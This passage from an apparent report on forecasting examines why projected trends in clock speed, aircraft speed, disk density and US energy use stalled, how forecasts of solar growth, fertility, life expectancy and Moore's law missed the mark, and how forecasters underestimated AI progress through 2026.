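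The ITRS recognized the power problem well before 2007. Its 2001 chapter on system drivers warned that by 2016, chips built with existing methods would exceed the power limits of their packages by a factor of more than 20. The chapter listed power management among the most daunting challenges for processors and explained how using several cores could reduce power consumption.

The 2005 edition of the ITRS lowered the estimated excess to nearly four times, for 2020. At least part of the reduction came from a more generous assumption about cooling. The 2005 edition projected that packages would handle 200 watts per square centimetre by the end of the period, while the 2001 edition had projected 50 with forced air. The 2005 edition also listed heat among the reasons clock speeds could not keep doubling, but only as an argument against very deep pipelines.

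In 2007, power began to limit the projected clock speed. Earlier projections were based on transistor speed and the number of gates per cycle. They left out heat, even though experts understood the problem and warnings about it appeared in another chapter.

### What insiders expected

People at Intel gave more vivid warnings than those in the roadmap. In 1999 Fred Pollack, a senior engineer there, showed a chart in which the heat processors produced per unit of area rose from the level of a hot plate towards that of a nuclear reactor. In 2001 Patrick Gelsinger, an Intel executive, projected that if designs kept developing in the same way, processors would match the heat per unit of area of a nuclear reactor by 2005, a rocket nozzle by 2010 and the surface of the sun by 2015. In 2003 Gordon Moore, the company's co-founder, presented figures in which leakage was a fast-growing part of a chip's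 power.

These projections showed what would happen if existing trends continued. Nobody expected to sell a processor as hot as the sun, so something had to change, but the charts didn't show whether it would be the clock speed, voltage, materials, cooling or chip layout. Intel's engineers had identified the heat problem years earlier, but the company at first bet that it could get around it and keep raising clock speeds. The Pentium 4 version that it released in early 2004 had 31 pipeline stages, up from about 20, to allow still higher frequencies.

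Academic and technical writing from the 1990s shows the same mixture. In a 1995 paper, Bijan Davari, Dennard and Ghavam Shahidi explained at length why the threshold voltage could not keep falling, and judged that leakage would remain manageable until 2004. The paper's guidelines ended in 2004, so the date was not a prediction of trouble the following year, however accurate it looks in hindsight. In a standard textbook, also from 1995, Jan Rabaey observed that power was becoming a dominant concern and that no new technology seemed ready to relieve it.

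The roadmap's tables marked a requirement in red when nobody knew a workable way to meet it in manufacturing, and people in the industry called a column full of red cells the "Red Brick Wall". The 1999 edition warned that the wall could block further shrinking by 2005, at features of about 100 nanometres. The 2001 edition brought the date forward to as early as 2003 because faster progress meant the industry would reach the wall sooner.

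Manufacturers passed 100 nanometres without stopping, and the ITRS later confirmed that memory chips with 90-nanometre features were in production in 2004. The forecast of a wall was therefore wrong about shrinking, though its date was close to when clock speeds stopped rising. The ITRS explained in 2001 that a red number might be one that the industry would eventually reach, perhaps late, or one that it would never reach, and the table marked both kinds the same way. Kahng's slides also define a red brick as something that requires billions of dollars in research. For a chip company, that is close to a call for investment, and much of the investment paid off.

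### Were the numbers only targets?

The ITRS's numbers were goals, which is a reasonable defence against the charge of bad forecasting. The 2001 edition described the roadmap as a challenge and focused on what the industry would have to develop to stay on its historical trends. It cautioned that treating every number as "on the road to sure implementation" would be a serious mistake. It also acknowledged that the main tables were partly a "top-down business incentive" to counter the technical groups' tendency to be conservative. Kahng listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among the roadmap's built-in tensions.

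Optimism made sense for such a document. Suppliers of manufacturing equipment need years to prepare, and a target that is too high wastes some research money, but one that is too low could leave them unready for a faster competitor. A company can therefore rationally prepare for an outcome it thinks has only a modest chance of happening.

Recent experience also favoured the optimists. The 1994 roadmap had projected that features would shrink to 0.7 times their previous size every three years, but manufacturers achieved this every two. Years later, Dennard was asked whether the clock revisions reflected wishful thinking. He declined to judge, but said that betting against Moore's law (the doubling of transistor counts about every two years) "was often a losing game". Premature predictions that the law was about to fail support his view.

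But his answer covers the number of transistors better than their speed. Moore's law and Dennard scaling are different trends, and someone who predicted in 2003 that clock speeds would stop rising while transistor counts kept doubling would have been right about both. The roadmap's success with shrinking transistors gave people confidence in a clock speed projection that also depended on voltage and heat.

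The defence has other weaknesses. The foreword to the 2003 edition states that the document "predicts the main trends in the semiconductor industry", so it is hard to read the document as purely a list of goals. The 2005 edition included a figure of 5.2 GHz for 2005 itself, too late for anyone to aim for it. Targets also have to be consistent with one another, and the 2003 clock, voltage and power figures apparently were not.

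The defence works for the experts, who knew how to read the tables and had written the warnings, but it does not make the tables good forecasts. An outsider who took the projected clock speeds at face value in 2005 would have expected them to be about 14 times as high in 2020 as they were. The industry foresaw the cause of the stall and roughly when it would become serious, but its official projection included neither.

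### What kept growing

The number of transistors per chip kept rising. *Clock Distribution in Microprocessors*, an Intel lecture (Young, 2005), gives 1.2 million for 1991 and 42 million for 2001, a doubling about every two years. Its figure for 2005 is 1.7 billion, but that is for a large server chip and exaggerates the pace. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion, which is still a doubling about every two years since 2001.

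Designers used many of the additional transistors to build more cores. The advantage follows from the same power formula. Replace one core with two, each running at half the frequency and half the voltage, and the total becomes

2 × C(V/2)²(f/2) = CV²f/4

Two cores running at half the clock speed and half the voltage can do the same work as one core for a quarter of the power, an example the ITRS used in both 2001 and 2005. In practice, leakage makes it difficult to halve the voltage, but a smaller reduction still saves power. The ITRS had already projected in 2001 that the number of cores would double with each generation, well before raising clock speeds stopped working.

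Extra cores only partly replaced a faster clock. A higher frequency speeds up almost any program without changes, whereas extra cores help only if programmers can divide the work among them. If a tenth of a program's running time is spent on steps that must happen one after another, no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast. After 2004, users of such programs saw speeds improve more slowly, and developers had to rewrite other programs to benefit from new hardware.

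Graphics processors took the parallel approach much further, because a computer can calculate the colours of many pixels at once. Neural network training can also be split into parts that run at the same time, since most of the work is multiplying large tables of numbers. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky trained AlexNet, the image-recognition system that drew wide attention to deep learning, on two Nvidia gaming graphics cards with 512 small cores each.

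The H100 runs below 2 GHz, about half the clock speed of the fastest Pentium 4. It can use 700 watts, far above the 200 that the ITRS considered affordable in 2007, because buyers of AI chips will pay for the cooling. But the H100 is also much larger, so it uses about 86 watts per square centimetre, compared with roughly 100 for the Pentium 4, even though it has nearly 90 times as many transistors in the same area. Heat still limited chips 18 years after the fastest Pentium 4, but the computation available for training AI had grown enormously without a faster clock.

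## What ended the growth of aircraft speed, hard-disk density and energy use?

Clock speeds stopped rising because of physical limits on voltage and heat. Aircraft speed, hard-disk density and American energy use also grew for decades and then fell below their trends, but physics still allowed a good deal more growth in all three.

### Aircraft speed

In 1906 Alberto Santos-Dumont set the first official airspeed record, 26 mph, in Paris. In July 1976 a Lockheed SR-71, an American spy plane, reached 2,193 mph over California. In the 50 years since, no crewed jet has officially flown faster.

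| Period | Record at start and end (mph) | Growth per year | Engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906–1913 | 26 to 127 | 26% | Piston |
| 1913–1939 | 127 to 469 | 5.3% | Piston |
| 1939–1955 | 469 to 822 | 3.5% | Jet from 1945 |
| 1955–1965 | 822 to 2,070 | 10% | Jet |
| 1965–1976 | 2,070 to 2,193 | 0.5% | Jet |
| 1976–2026 | 2,193 | 0 | – |

From 1913 to 1965 the airspeed record doubled about every 13 years, though not smoothly. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* treats the series as two linear trends, with the record rising by 16 mph a year until the mid-1950s and then by 129 mph a year until 1965.

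Aircraft speed records kept rising in the 1940s because jet engines were ready to succeed piston engines. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, and piston-engined aircraft gained little speed beyond about that point. Their 1939 record of 469 mph stood for 30 years, and the fastest one in 2017 was only 13% faster. A British jet set the first official record after the war, at 606 mph.

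Growth in aircraft speed had effectively ended by the mid-1960s, right after its fastest decade since the First World War. The last record dates from 1976, which makes the trend look longer than it was. The SR-71 set that record 12 years after its first flight, and a close relative had already set the 1965 record.

Some people had extended the speed curve much further. In *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine (1961) described a chart of the highest speeds people had reached on foot, on horseback, and in trains, aircraft and rockets. By his account, US Air Force researchers drew it in 1953 and used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital velocity late in 1957, which Sputnik did that October. Stine is the only source for the story of the 1953 chart, but his own predictions are in print. He noticed that the speed of each kind of vehicle levelled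 off and a faster kind took over, and that the combined curve bent upwards even on a logarithmic scale, roughly as hyperbolic growth does. He correctly expected people in orbit in 1961, but he also expected "near-infinite speeds by 1982" and thought that forecast might be too cautious.

The writer Damien Broderick (1997) later objected that Stine's curves joined up four or five unrelated histories. They did, but the speed curve had also given two good short-range forecasts. Its bigger weakness was that it didn't account for how a faster vehicle would work or who would pay for it. Stine admitted that he had no idea how anyone would reach such speeds, and he didn't discuss who would pay. The crew of Apollo 10 reached about 24,800 mph in 1969, and nobody travelled faster in the next 50 years.

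Forecasts for airliners were more modest, but governments spent large sums on them. Invention & Technology's *Going Nowhere Fast* quotes Robert Six, the president of Continental Airlines, telling stockholders in 1959 that a supersonic airliner would cost about two and a half times as much as a subsonic jet and be more than three times as productive. That year, a British government committee estimated that the market might support 150 to 500 supersonic airliners. In 1961 the manufacturer Douglas published a design for an airliner that would fly at three times the speed of sound. According to the aviation history site AirVectors, Douglas thought it could be flying by 1970 and forecast a market for hundreds.

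*The Supersonic Transport as an Instrument of National Power* (Hackney, 1966) called supersonic airliners a logical step because "each generation of air transports has flown higher and faster". But the thesis, by an Air Force officer who had spent four years in the American programme, also gives a reason for doubt: developing the aircraft would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion, compared with $200 million to $300 million for a large subsonic one. Hackney accepted that the government would have to help with development, but wrote that any direct subsidy would mean the programme had failed.

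Six's argument can be checked against Concorde, the British-French airliner that entered service in 1976. An airliner's output is its seats multiplied by its speed and hours in the air. Concorde flew about 2.4 times as fast as a Boeing 747 but had about a quarter of the seats, so it produced 0.6 times as many seat-miles per hour, and it cost twice as much to buy. By Six's figures, an airline would spend about 2.5/3, or 0.8 times as much on aircraft for the same output, but with Concorde it had to spend 2/0.6, or more than three times as much. Even this assumes equal hours in the air, and British Airways' Concordes averaged 2.6 hours a day when the airline had expected 7.5.

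Concorde had few seats because supersonic flight takes five to seven times as much fuel as subsonic flight. The thin shape that works best above the speed of sound also gives poor lift at take-off. Only about 6% of Concorde's weight could be passengers and cargo, compared with 20% for a 747. With 2% less range, Concorde could not have crossed the Atlantic. Six was comparing supersonic aircraft with the jets of 1959, but by the time Concorde carried passengers, the 747 had made ordinary transatlantic flights much cheaper and the oil crisis had made fuel more expensive.

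Noise closed many routes to supersonic aircraft, because their shock waves reach the ground as a loud boom. When the US government tested repeated booms over Oklahoma City in 1964, 27% of residents said they could not accept them. In 1973, the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over land.

Boeing won the American contest to design a supersonic airliner. It had paid for the 747 itself but opposed contributing even a quarter of the supersonic airliner's cost. Congress ended the programme in 1971, after the government had spent more than $800 million. Britain and France continued with Concorde, largely because their treaty had no exit clause, while costs rose to about five times the first estimate. Airlines had held options on more than 100 Concordes, but nearly all of those airlines cancelled. Only 14 entered service, all with the two countries' national airlines,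 which bought them far below cost and retired them in 2003.

Smithsonian magazine's *Why We Don't Have an SST* disputes the economic explanation, arguing that politics and entrenched business interests misdirected technically feasible projects. The ban on flying over land was a political decision, and it shrank the market. But other airlines did not want Concorde even though Britain and France paid for its development and offered it at a steep discount.

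Military demand faded because satellites took over much of the SR-71's work, leaving little reason to pay for a faster replacement. A faster plane would also have been hard to build. The director of the CIA said of the SR-71's predecessor that every step above Mach 2 brought "a whole series of totally unforeseen problems", many of them caused by heat. Faster flight was still possible. A crewed rocket plane, the X-15, reached 4,519 mph in 1967, and an uncrewed NASA aircraft with an air-breathing engine reached 6,755 mph in 2004.

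Airliners today fly at about the speed of Boeing's first jet airliner, the 707. *Nothing Lasts Forever* (Reed, 2011) points out that innovation moved from speed to capacity, range, fuel efficiency and safety. Around 1980 the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, correctly expected subsonic aircraft to dominate long-range travel for the rest of the century. Several companies are now trying to revive supersonic travel, and NASA has built the X-59 aircraft to make the sonic boom quieter. Electronic Specifier's *Supersonic air travel* argues that a quieter boom does nothing about the drag and cost of supersonic flight.

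### Hard-disk density

IBM's first disk drive stored 2,000 bits per square inch in 1956. Fifty years later, a Seagate drive stored 108 billion, according to *Seventy Years of Disk Drives* (Kryder, 2006), a set of slides by Seagate's chief technology officer. Density grew by 43% a year on average, doubling about every two years.

Kryder's law describes a faster trend. Network Computing's *Storage Density & Kryder's Law* gives it as a thousandfold increase in density every 10.5 years, or a doubling about every 13 months. The industry kept up that pace only for a time around the turn of the century, and by the time of the article density had grown 30% to 40% a year for three years. Although the law is named after Mark Kryder, his own forecasts assumed growth of 40% a year.

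A disk stores each bit in a group of tiny magnetic grains. To keep the signal readable, the number of grains per bit has to stay about the same, so smaller bits need smaller grains. But heat can flip a small grain's magnetisation by chance. The average time before this happens is

τ = (1/f₀) · e^(KV/kT)

where V is the grain's volume, K measures how strongly the material holds its magnetic direction, kT is the thermal energy, and f₀ is the number of times per second that heat gives the grain a chance to flip. Take f₀ as a billion. If KV/kT is 60, a grain keeps its direction for more than three billion years. If engineers make it a third smaller, it lasts about seven years, and at half the original volume it lasts three hours.

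The solution is a material with a higher K, such as an iron-platinum alloy. According to Kryder's slides, such a material could store data at ten times the density of the materials then in use. But a higher K also makes the grains harder to write on, and no recording head could produce a strong enough magnetic field to do it. Heat-assisted recording solves this with a laser that briefly warms a tiny spot so that the head can write there before it cools.

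Seagate knew both the limit and the solution well in advance. Kryder predicted in his slides that perpendicular recording, the new method of 2006, would reach its limit at about one terabit (a trillion bits) per square inch in around 2012. The slides show heat-assisted drives on sale by 2014 and a density of 14 terabits per square inch in 2020. *Hard Drive Directions* (Anderson, 2009) includes a Seagate roadmap from three years later, which has the same 40% growth rate and again marks where further innovations would be needed.

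Kryder then made a similar forecast with Chang Soo Kim, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University. *What Comes After Hard Drives?* (2009) projected that a 2.5-inch drive with two disks would hold more than 14 terabytes (TB) in 2020 and cost about $40 if progress continued at its current pace. At the time, a typical drive held 0.5 TB and cost about $100. The price per terabyte would have to fall by a factor of 70 in 11 years, or about 32% a year.

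The 2006 forecast was accurate at first. Kryder expected a desktop drive with four disks to hold 3 TB in 2010, and Western Digital released one that year. For 2014 he expected 3 TB on each disk, but the best drives held about 1.3 TB per disk. In 2020 the best drives held about 2 TB per disk, at a density of just over one terabit per square inch, a fourteenth of the forecast. Capacity per disk had grown by about 40% a year until 2010. It kept growing over the next decade, but by only about 10% a year.

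The drive that Kryder and Kim described did not exist in 2020. A 2.5-inch drive with two disks held at most 2 TB and cost around $60 or more, so a terabyte in that format cost at least ten times what they had forecast. Large desktop drives cost roughly $15 to $20 per terabyte, still more than five times the forecast.

The Register (2014) reported that most 2.5-inch drives held 0.5 TB per disk and said the 2020 forecast would not come true. It gave the forecast as 40 TB rather than 14 TB, which made the target look harder to reach than it was. Even so, reaching 14 TB with two disks would have required capacity per disk to grow around 50% a year for six years.

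Kryder was about right on the density at which the old technology would reach its limit, but he expected its replacement too early. CDRinfo's *Hard Drive Densities To Double by 2016* reports that Seagate achieved one terabit per square inch with heat-assisted recording in its laboratory in March 2012. Turning this into a cheap and reliable product took much longer. In July 2013 Seagate was projecting heat-assisted drives in 2014 and Western Digital in 2016, according to engineer David Rosenthal's data-storage blog, DSHR's Blog (2013). In March 2016 the drives were still about a year away, with Seagate planning to ship them the following year (DSHR's Blog, 2016). In January 2024 Seagate announced a 30 TB heat-assisted drive for volume production. Its ten disks held 3 TB each, the capacity per disk that Kryder had forecast for 2014.

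Optimism about heat-assisted drives probably made the wait for them worse. Manufacturers could raise density in the meantime with shingled recording, in which data tracks partly overlap, but this required either expensive extra memory on the drive or major changes to operating systems. Rosenthal explained in 2013 that if heat-assisted drives were a year away, there would hardly be time to benefit from the work on shingling, but if they were four or five years away, shingling might be the only way to make even modest progress.

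Slides from IBM (2013) explain why prices followed density. The storage manufacturers ship equals the density multiplied by the area of disk they make. When density rises quickly, they can ship far more storage from much the same factories, so each byte gets cheaper. When density rises slowly, they have to make more disk area to ship more storage, which is expensive. Floods in Thailand also pushed up prices by damaging disk factories in 2011, but they can't explain a decade of slow growth in density.

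Manufacturers responded by fitting more disks into each drive. The largest drives of 2020 had nine, in a case filled with helium to reduce drag, so capacity per drive grew about twice as fast as capacity per disk. Forecasts had become realistic by December 2016. A TrendFocus report discussed on DSHR's Blog forecast 20 TB drives by 2020, which was about right. Flash memory replaced disks in most laptops. Kryder and Kim had expected flash to reach technical limits before 2020, but its makers began stacking memory cells in layers and kept cutting the cost.

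### US energy use

American energy use grew by around 3.6% a year in the two decades before 1973, and electricity use by about 7%. In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to the United States. Oil prices rose steeply, then jumped again after the Iranian revolution of 1979. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared earlier forecasts for the year 2000 with what happened. The table gives some of these forecasts in exajoules (EJ).

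| Forecast | Year made | Energy use in 2000 (EJ) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, medium case | 1963 | 141 | +37% |
| Dupree and West, the last official forecast before the embargo | 1972 | 201 | +95% |
| Dupree's revision | 1975 | 172 | +67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson | 1979 | 168 | +63% |
| Actual | – | 103 | – |

Dupree and West forecast energy use by extending its growth rate of 3.6% a year. Growth from 1972 to 2000 averaged about 1.1% a year, so their forecast for 2000 was almost double actual use. Actual use was also at the very bottom of the range of dozens of 1970s forecasts collected in a US Department of Energy review. Craig and colleagues conclude that forecasters' estimates were too high and that they were much too confident in them.

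The oldest of the four forecasts was the most accurate, partly by luck. Resources for the Future, a research institute, underestimated growth in the 1960s and missed the slowdown of the 1970s, and the two errors cancelled out in 1980. After that, its forecast was increasingly too high. Looking back on the forecast two decades after it was made, its lead author, Hans Landsberg, wrote that "one is a captive of the time of writing or calculating".

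The forecasts came down slowly. Dupree's 1975 revision accounted for higher prices and new government policies, yet it removed only 30% of the eventual error in the forecast for 2000. The United States used about 76 EJ of energy in 1975, roughly 9% less than on the old path. Starting from that lower level and keeping the old growth rate would have cut the forecast for 2000 from 201 EJ to about 183 EJ. Dupree cut it to 172 EJ, which still assumed growth of 3.3% a year. Keeping the old growth rate after a shock, as Farmer and Lafond's random walk does, is sensible when that rate is stable, but here it had changed.

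More elaborate methods did not help much. Six years after the embargo, Hudson and Jorgenson forecast energy use in 2000 with an econometric model, which estimates from past data how energy use responds to prices and incomes. The oil and electricity prices they assumed for 2000 turned out to be about right, but their forecast was 63% too high. Craig and colleagues cite later work showing that models of this type give the correct energy use for 2000 only with prices several times higher than the real ones.

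Higher prices therefore began the slowdown in energy use, partly by prompting changes that lasted after prices fell. People use fuel to get heat, light and transport, so when it became expensive they had reason to buy insulation and more efficient cars and machines. Governments also wrote efficiency standards into law. When oil became cheaper in the 1980s, the standards stayed in force and the insulation stayed in place. Hudson and Jorgenson's model treated the response to prices as fixed, so it could not represent these improvements. The economy also grew more slowly than forecasters had assumed.

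Analysts who asked what people used energy for did better. In the summer of 1973, before the embargo, an American Physical Society study found that better engineering could save a great deal of energy. In the late 1970s the California Energy Commission noticed that nearly every household in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning, so new installations could add little to electricity demand. It correctly concluded that demand would grow more slowly.

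Amory Lovins, who argued for efficiency and renewable energy, published a scenario in the 1970s that matched total energy use in 2000 almost exactly. The match overstates the scenario's accuracy, because it had energy use falling by 2000, when actual use was rising, and it included no nuclear power. Still, Lovins recognised how much efficiency could improve, which most forecasters did not. In a survey of nearly 200 energy experts, those who favoured growth and nuclear power gave his study the lowest possible grade for quality, and those who favoured conservation gave it an A minus.

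Errors in forecasting electricity use were especially expensive. In the 1960s Chauncey Starr observed that the share of US energy going into electricity generation had been growing by 2.6% a year, and projected that it would reach 50% in 2000. The actual share was 33%. At that growth rate the share would have reached 100% in about 2027, but Starr did not consider where the growth would have to stop. Forecasts like this, along with optimistic cost estimates, encouraged utilities to order nuclear power plants. After the oil shocks, growth in electricity use fell to a few percent a year, and utilities cancelled many of their planned plants.

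Some of these forecasts were also meant to promote a product. According to Craig and colleagues, the Atomic Energy Commission designed its 1962 projection of electricity demand to show a need for nuclear plants. But forecasters with nothing to sell made similar errors, so this motive does not explain the whole pattern.

Energy use still grew by 1.7% a year in the 1990s. But in 2019 it was about the same as in 2000, even though the economy had grown by more than 40% and forecasters before 1973 had assumed that energy use and economic output would rise together.

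### Three causes short of a physical limit

Aircraft speed stopped rising because nobody would pay for faster planes, disk density slowed because the successor technology was late, and energy use stopped following its trend because prices changed what people wanted. These causes overlap a little, since expensive fuel also hurt Concorde, but they differ in how easily growth can resume. Disk density rose again once heat-assisted recording was ready, with 3 TB disks going on sale and 3.6 TB disks following about a year later. Energy use did not return to its old growth when oil became cheaper in the 1980s, and no jet has been faster than the SR-71 despite half a century of better engines and materials.

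## How often have forecasters announced the end too early?

Kryder, the ITRS and most energy forecasters of the early 1970s expected growth to last longer than it did. Forecasters have also predicted the end of growth too early, and some institutions have done so year after year.

### Solar power

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes a *World Energy Outlook* every year. In the main scenario of the 2018 edition, annual solar installations declined steadily to 90 gigawatts (GW) in 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The world installed 605 GW in 2025, almost seven times as much, by the IEA count in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). The IEA also got a short-range forecast wrong. Installations rose in 2020, although early in the pandemic the IEA had expected them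 to fall from 109 GW in 2019 to just over 90 GW, according to PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records*.

Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, drew the best-known chart of these errors. It shows actual installations climbing steeply, while each IEA projection branches off almost flat from a higher point than the one before.

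The IEA's main scenario assumed that governments would renew their existing policies when they expired, without strengthening them, so it was not strictly a forecast. Koomey, in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, infers that the IEA treated policy as the main cause of solar's growth, and so assumed that constant policy would mean constant annual installations. But the cost of solar panels had historically fallen by 20% to 25% with each doubling of cumulative production. The world had about 500 GW of solar in 2018. Installing another 100 GW a year for 20 years would multiply that by five, which is 2.3 doublings, and cut costs by 40% to 50%. Buyers would probably want more panels each year at those prices, even if policy stayed constant. Koomey also suspects that the IEA's model contained an arbitrary limit on the share of wind and solar power, because he and his colleagues had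 found such limits in a US government model.

Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer examined the IEA's outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and report in pv magazine that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. But for solar, even the IEA's 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions had annual installations peaking at 657 GW in 2040. Installations already reached 664 GW in 2025, according to SolarPower Europe, an industry body whose counts are higher than the IEA's.

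### Births and life expectancy

The United Nations made a similar error about a falling trend. Birth rates in many countries have declined steadily, and a chart of successive UN projections in Astral Codex Ten shows that the UN repeatedly expected them to level off soon. Its 2010 projections assumed that low-fertility countries would in the long run move back towards 2.1 children per woman, the level at which a population replaces itself. This seemed reasonable because several European countries had recovered from very low rates. But South Korea's rate fell from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, before rising slightly in 2024.

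Experts on life expectancy have been announcing a limit for much longer. The trend they doubted is linear, not exponential, but the mistake is the same. In *Broken limits to life expectancy*, Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) tracked the highest female life expectancy in any country each year. This record rose by almost three months a year for 160 years, from about 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan.

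Oeppen and Vaupel compared that line with the ceilings that experts had proposed. In 1928 Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could reach "in the light of present knowledge" and calculated a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years. Non-Maori women in New Zealand had already reached 65.93 in 1921. In 1990 Jay Olshansky and colleagues argued that life expectancy at age 50 should not exceed 35 more years unless somebody found a way to slow ageing itself. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996. The ceilings published from 1928 to 1990 lasted an average of five years.

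Oeppen and Vaupel recommended extending the line, which would take the record to 100 years in about six decades. *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?* replied that the pace had varied, and that progress against heart disease had raised life expectancy more slowly than earlier progress against infections. Extending the line has been too optimistic so far. By 2024 it would have reached about 90 years, but Japanese women's life expectancy was 87.1. That year Olshansky and colleagues reported that gains in the longest-lived countries had slowed since 1990. The ceiling they had proposed earlier was too low, but they were right to expect slower progress.

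### Moore's law

Many predictions that Moore's law would end were based on a real obstacle. In 1999 David Muller and colleagues at Bell Labs studied the insulating layer of silicon dioxide inside a transistor. They calculated that the layer could not work if it was thinner than 0.7 nanometres, about four silicon atoms, and that 1.2 nanometres was the practical minimum. On the industry's existing path, the layer would be less than a nanometre thick by 2012. *Nature* published the result with a commentary titled "The end of the road for silicon?". The layer did stop thinning at about 1.2 nanometres in the early 2000s, but a new insulator let transistors keep shrinking.

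In 2013 Robert Colwell, a former Intel chip designer then working for the US military's research agency, said Moore's law could be declared dead in 2020 at the earliest, though it might be 2022. He expected economics to end it before physics did. The last edition of the ITRS, published in 2016, projected that transistors would stop shrinking after 2021 because smaller ones would no longer be worth the expense. Yet Nvidia's leading AI processor went from 80 billion transistors in 2022 to 208 billion in 2024, and the chipmaker TSMC began mass production of its "2-nanometre" chips in late 2025.

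Colwell and the ITRS were closer to the truth than those figures suggest. Nvidia reached 208 billion transistors by joining two chips, each with only 30% more than its 2022 chip. The "2-nanometre" label no longer describes the size of any part of the transistor. Intel conceded in 2015 that its doublings were taking about two and a half years. The number of transistors in one package kept growing quickly, but the shrinking that used to drive that growth slowed down.

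### Claims that AI had hit a wall

In November 2024 several news organisations reported that OpenAI's next large model was a smaller improvement than the company had hoped for. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, wrote that large language models had reached the point of diminishing returns. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, had levelled off. The usual explanation was that companies were running short of good new text and that larger training runs were bringing smaller improvements.

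The claim about pre-training held up fairly well. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it was a modest improvement for its size. But two months before the reports, the company had released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. METR put the time horizon of the best public model in October 2024 at about half an hour. A successor to o1, called o3, was released in April 2025 and reached 110 minutes.

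GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, and the computer scientist Cal Newport argued in the *New Yorker* that progress on language models might have stalled. He thought companies had turned to refining models after pre-training, which could not produce gains as large as pre-training once had. METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Six months later, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's at about 12 hours.

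Also in August 2025, the forecaster Robert de Neufville made the narrower claim that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He thought they might be the wrong tool because they seemed poor at producing original insights. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) wrote that the claim had probably been true when he made it but that AI forecasters were now close to human performance. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares a team of the best AI forecasters with a team of professionals. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the AI team trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by a statistically insignificant 0.26 in summer 2026. But four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every AI.

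### How forecasters did on AI

These examples come from conspicuous forecasters, so a broader comparison is more useful. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) scored forecasts of the previous 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

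Some of the forecasts come from a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which Todd joined in August 2025. *AI 2027* is a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by end of 2025 |
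| Time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

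The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would take until about 2054 to solve a problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each. Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%, but he reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such progress. Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

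Some forecasts were accurate or too aggressive. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by this point. Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may turn out too high, and events overall moved at 70% to 90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*.

The misses in the table also share a cause, so they are closer to one large surprise than to six separate ones. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last or revert to the older, slower trend, and that his forecasts often fell halfway between the two. The faster trend continued, so anyone who hedged the same way would have been too low on mathematics, programming and time horizons at once.

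Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* describes an earlier study by the Forecasting Research Institute in which both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI. In 2022, the experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025.

In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, published on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra of METR explains that her forecast was too cautious even though it extended the trend in AI time horizons. On 14 January 2026, the longest time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. At the rate since 2019, slightly less than two doublings a year, it would reach a little under 20 hours by December. Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend continued, and gave a 20% chance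 of more than about 40 hours. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Going from five hours to 24 takes 2.3 doublings, and 1.3 of them had apparently happened within weeks of the forecast. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was more than 100 hours.

The 12-hour figure has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so by itself it hardly refutes the forecast. Cotra put more weight on the individual tasks. METR's collection had 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Around the same time, the next model release also exceeded an S-curve that a Wharton team had just fitted to METR's data.

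### Right about the bottleneck, wrong about the trend

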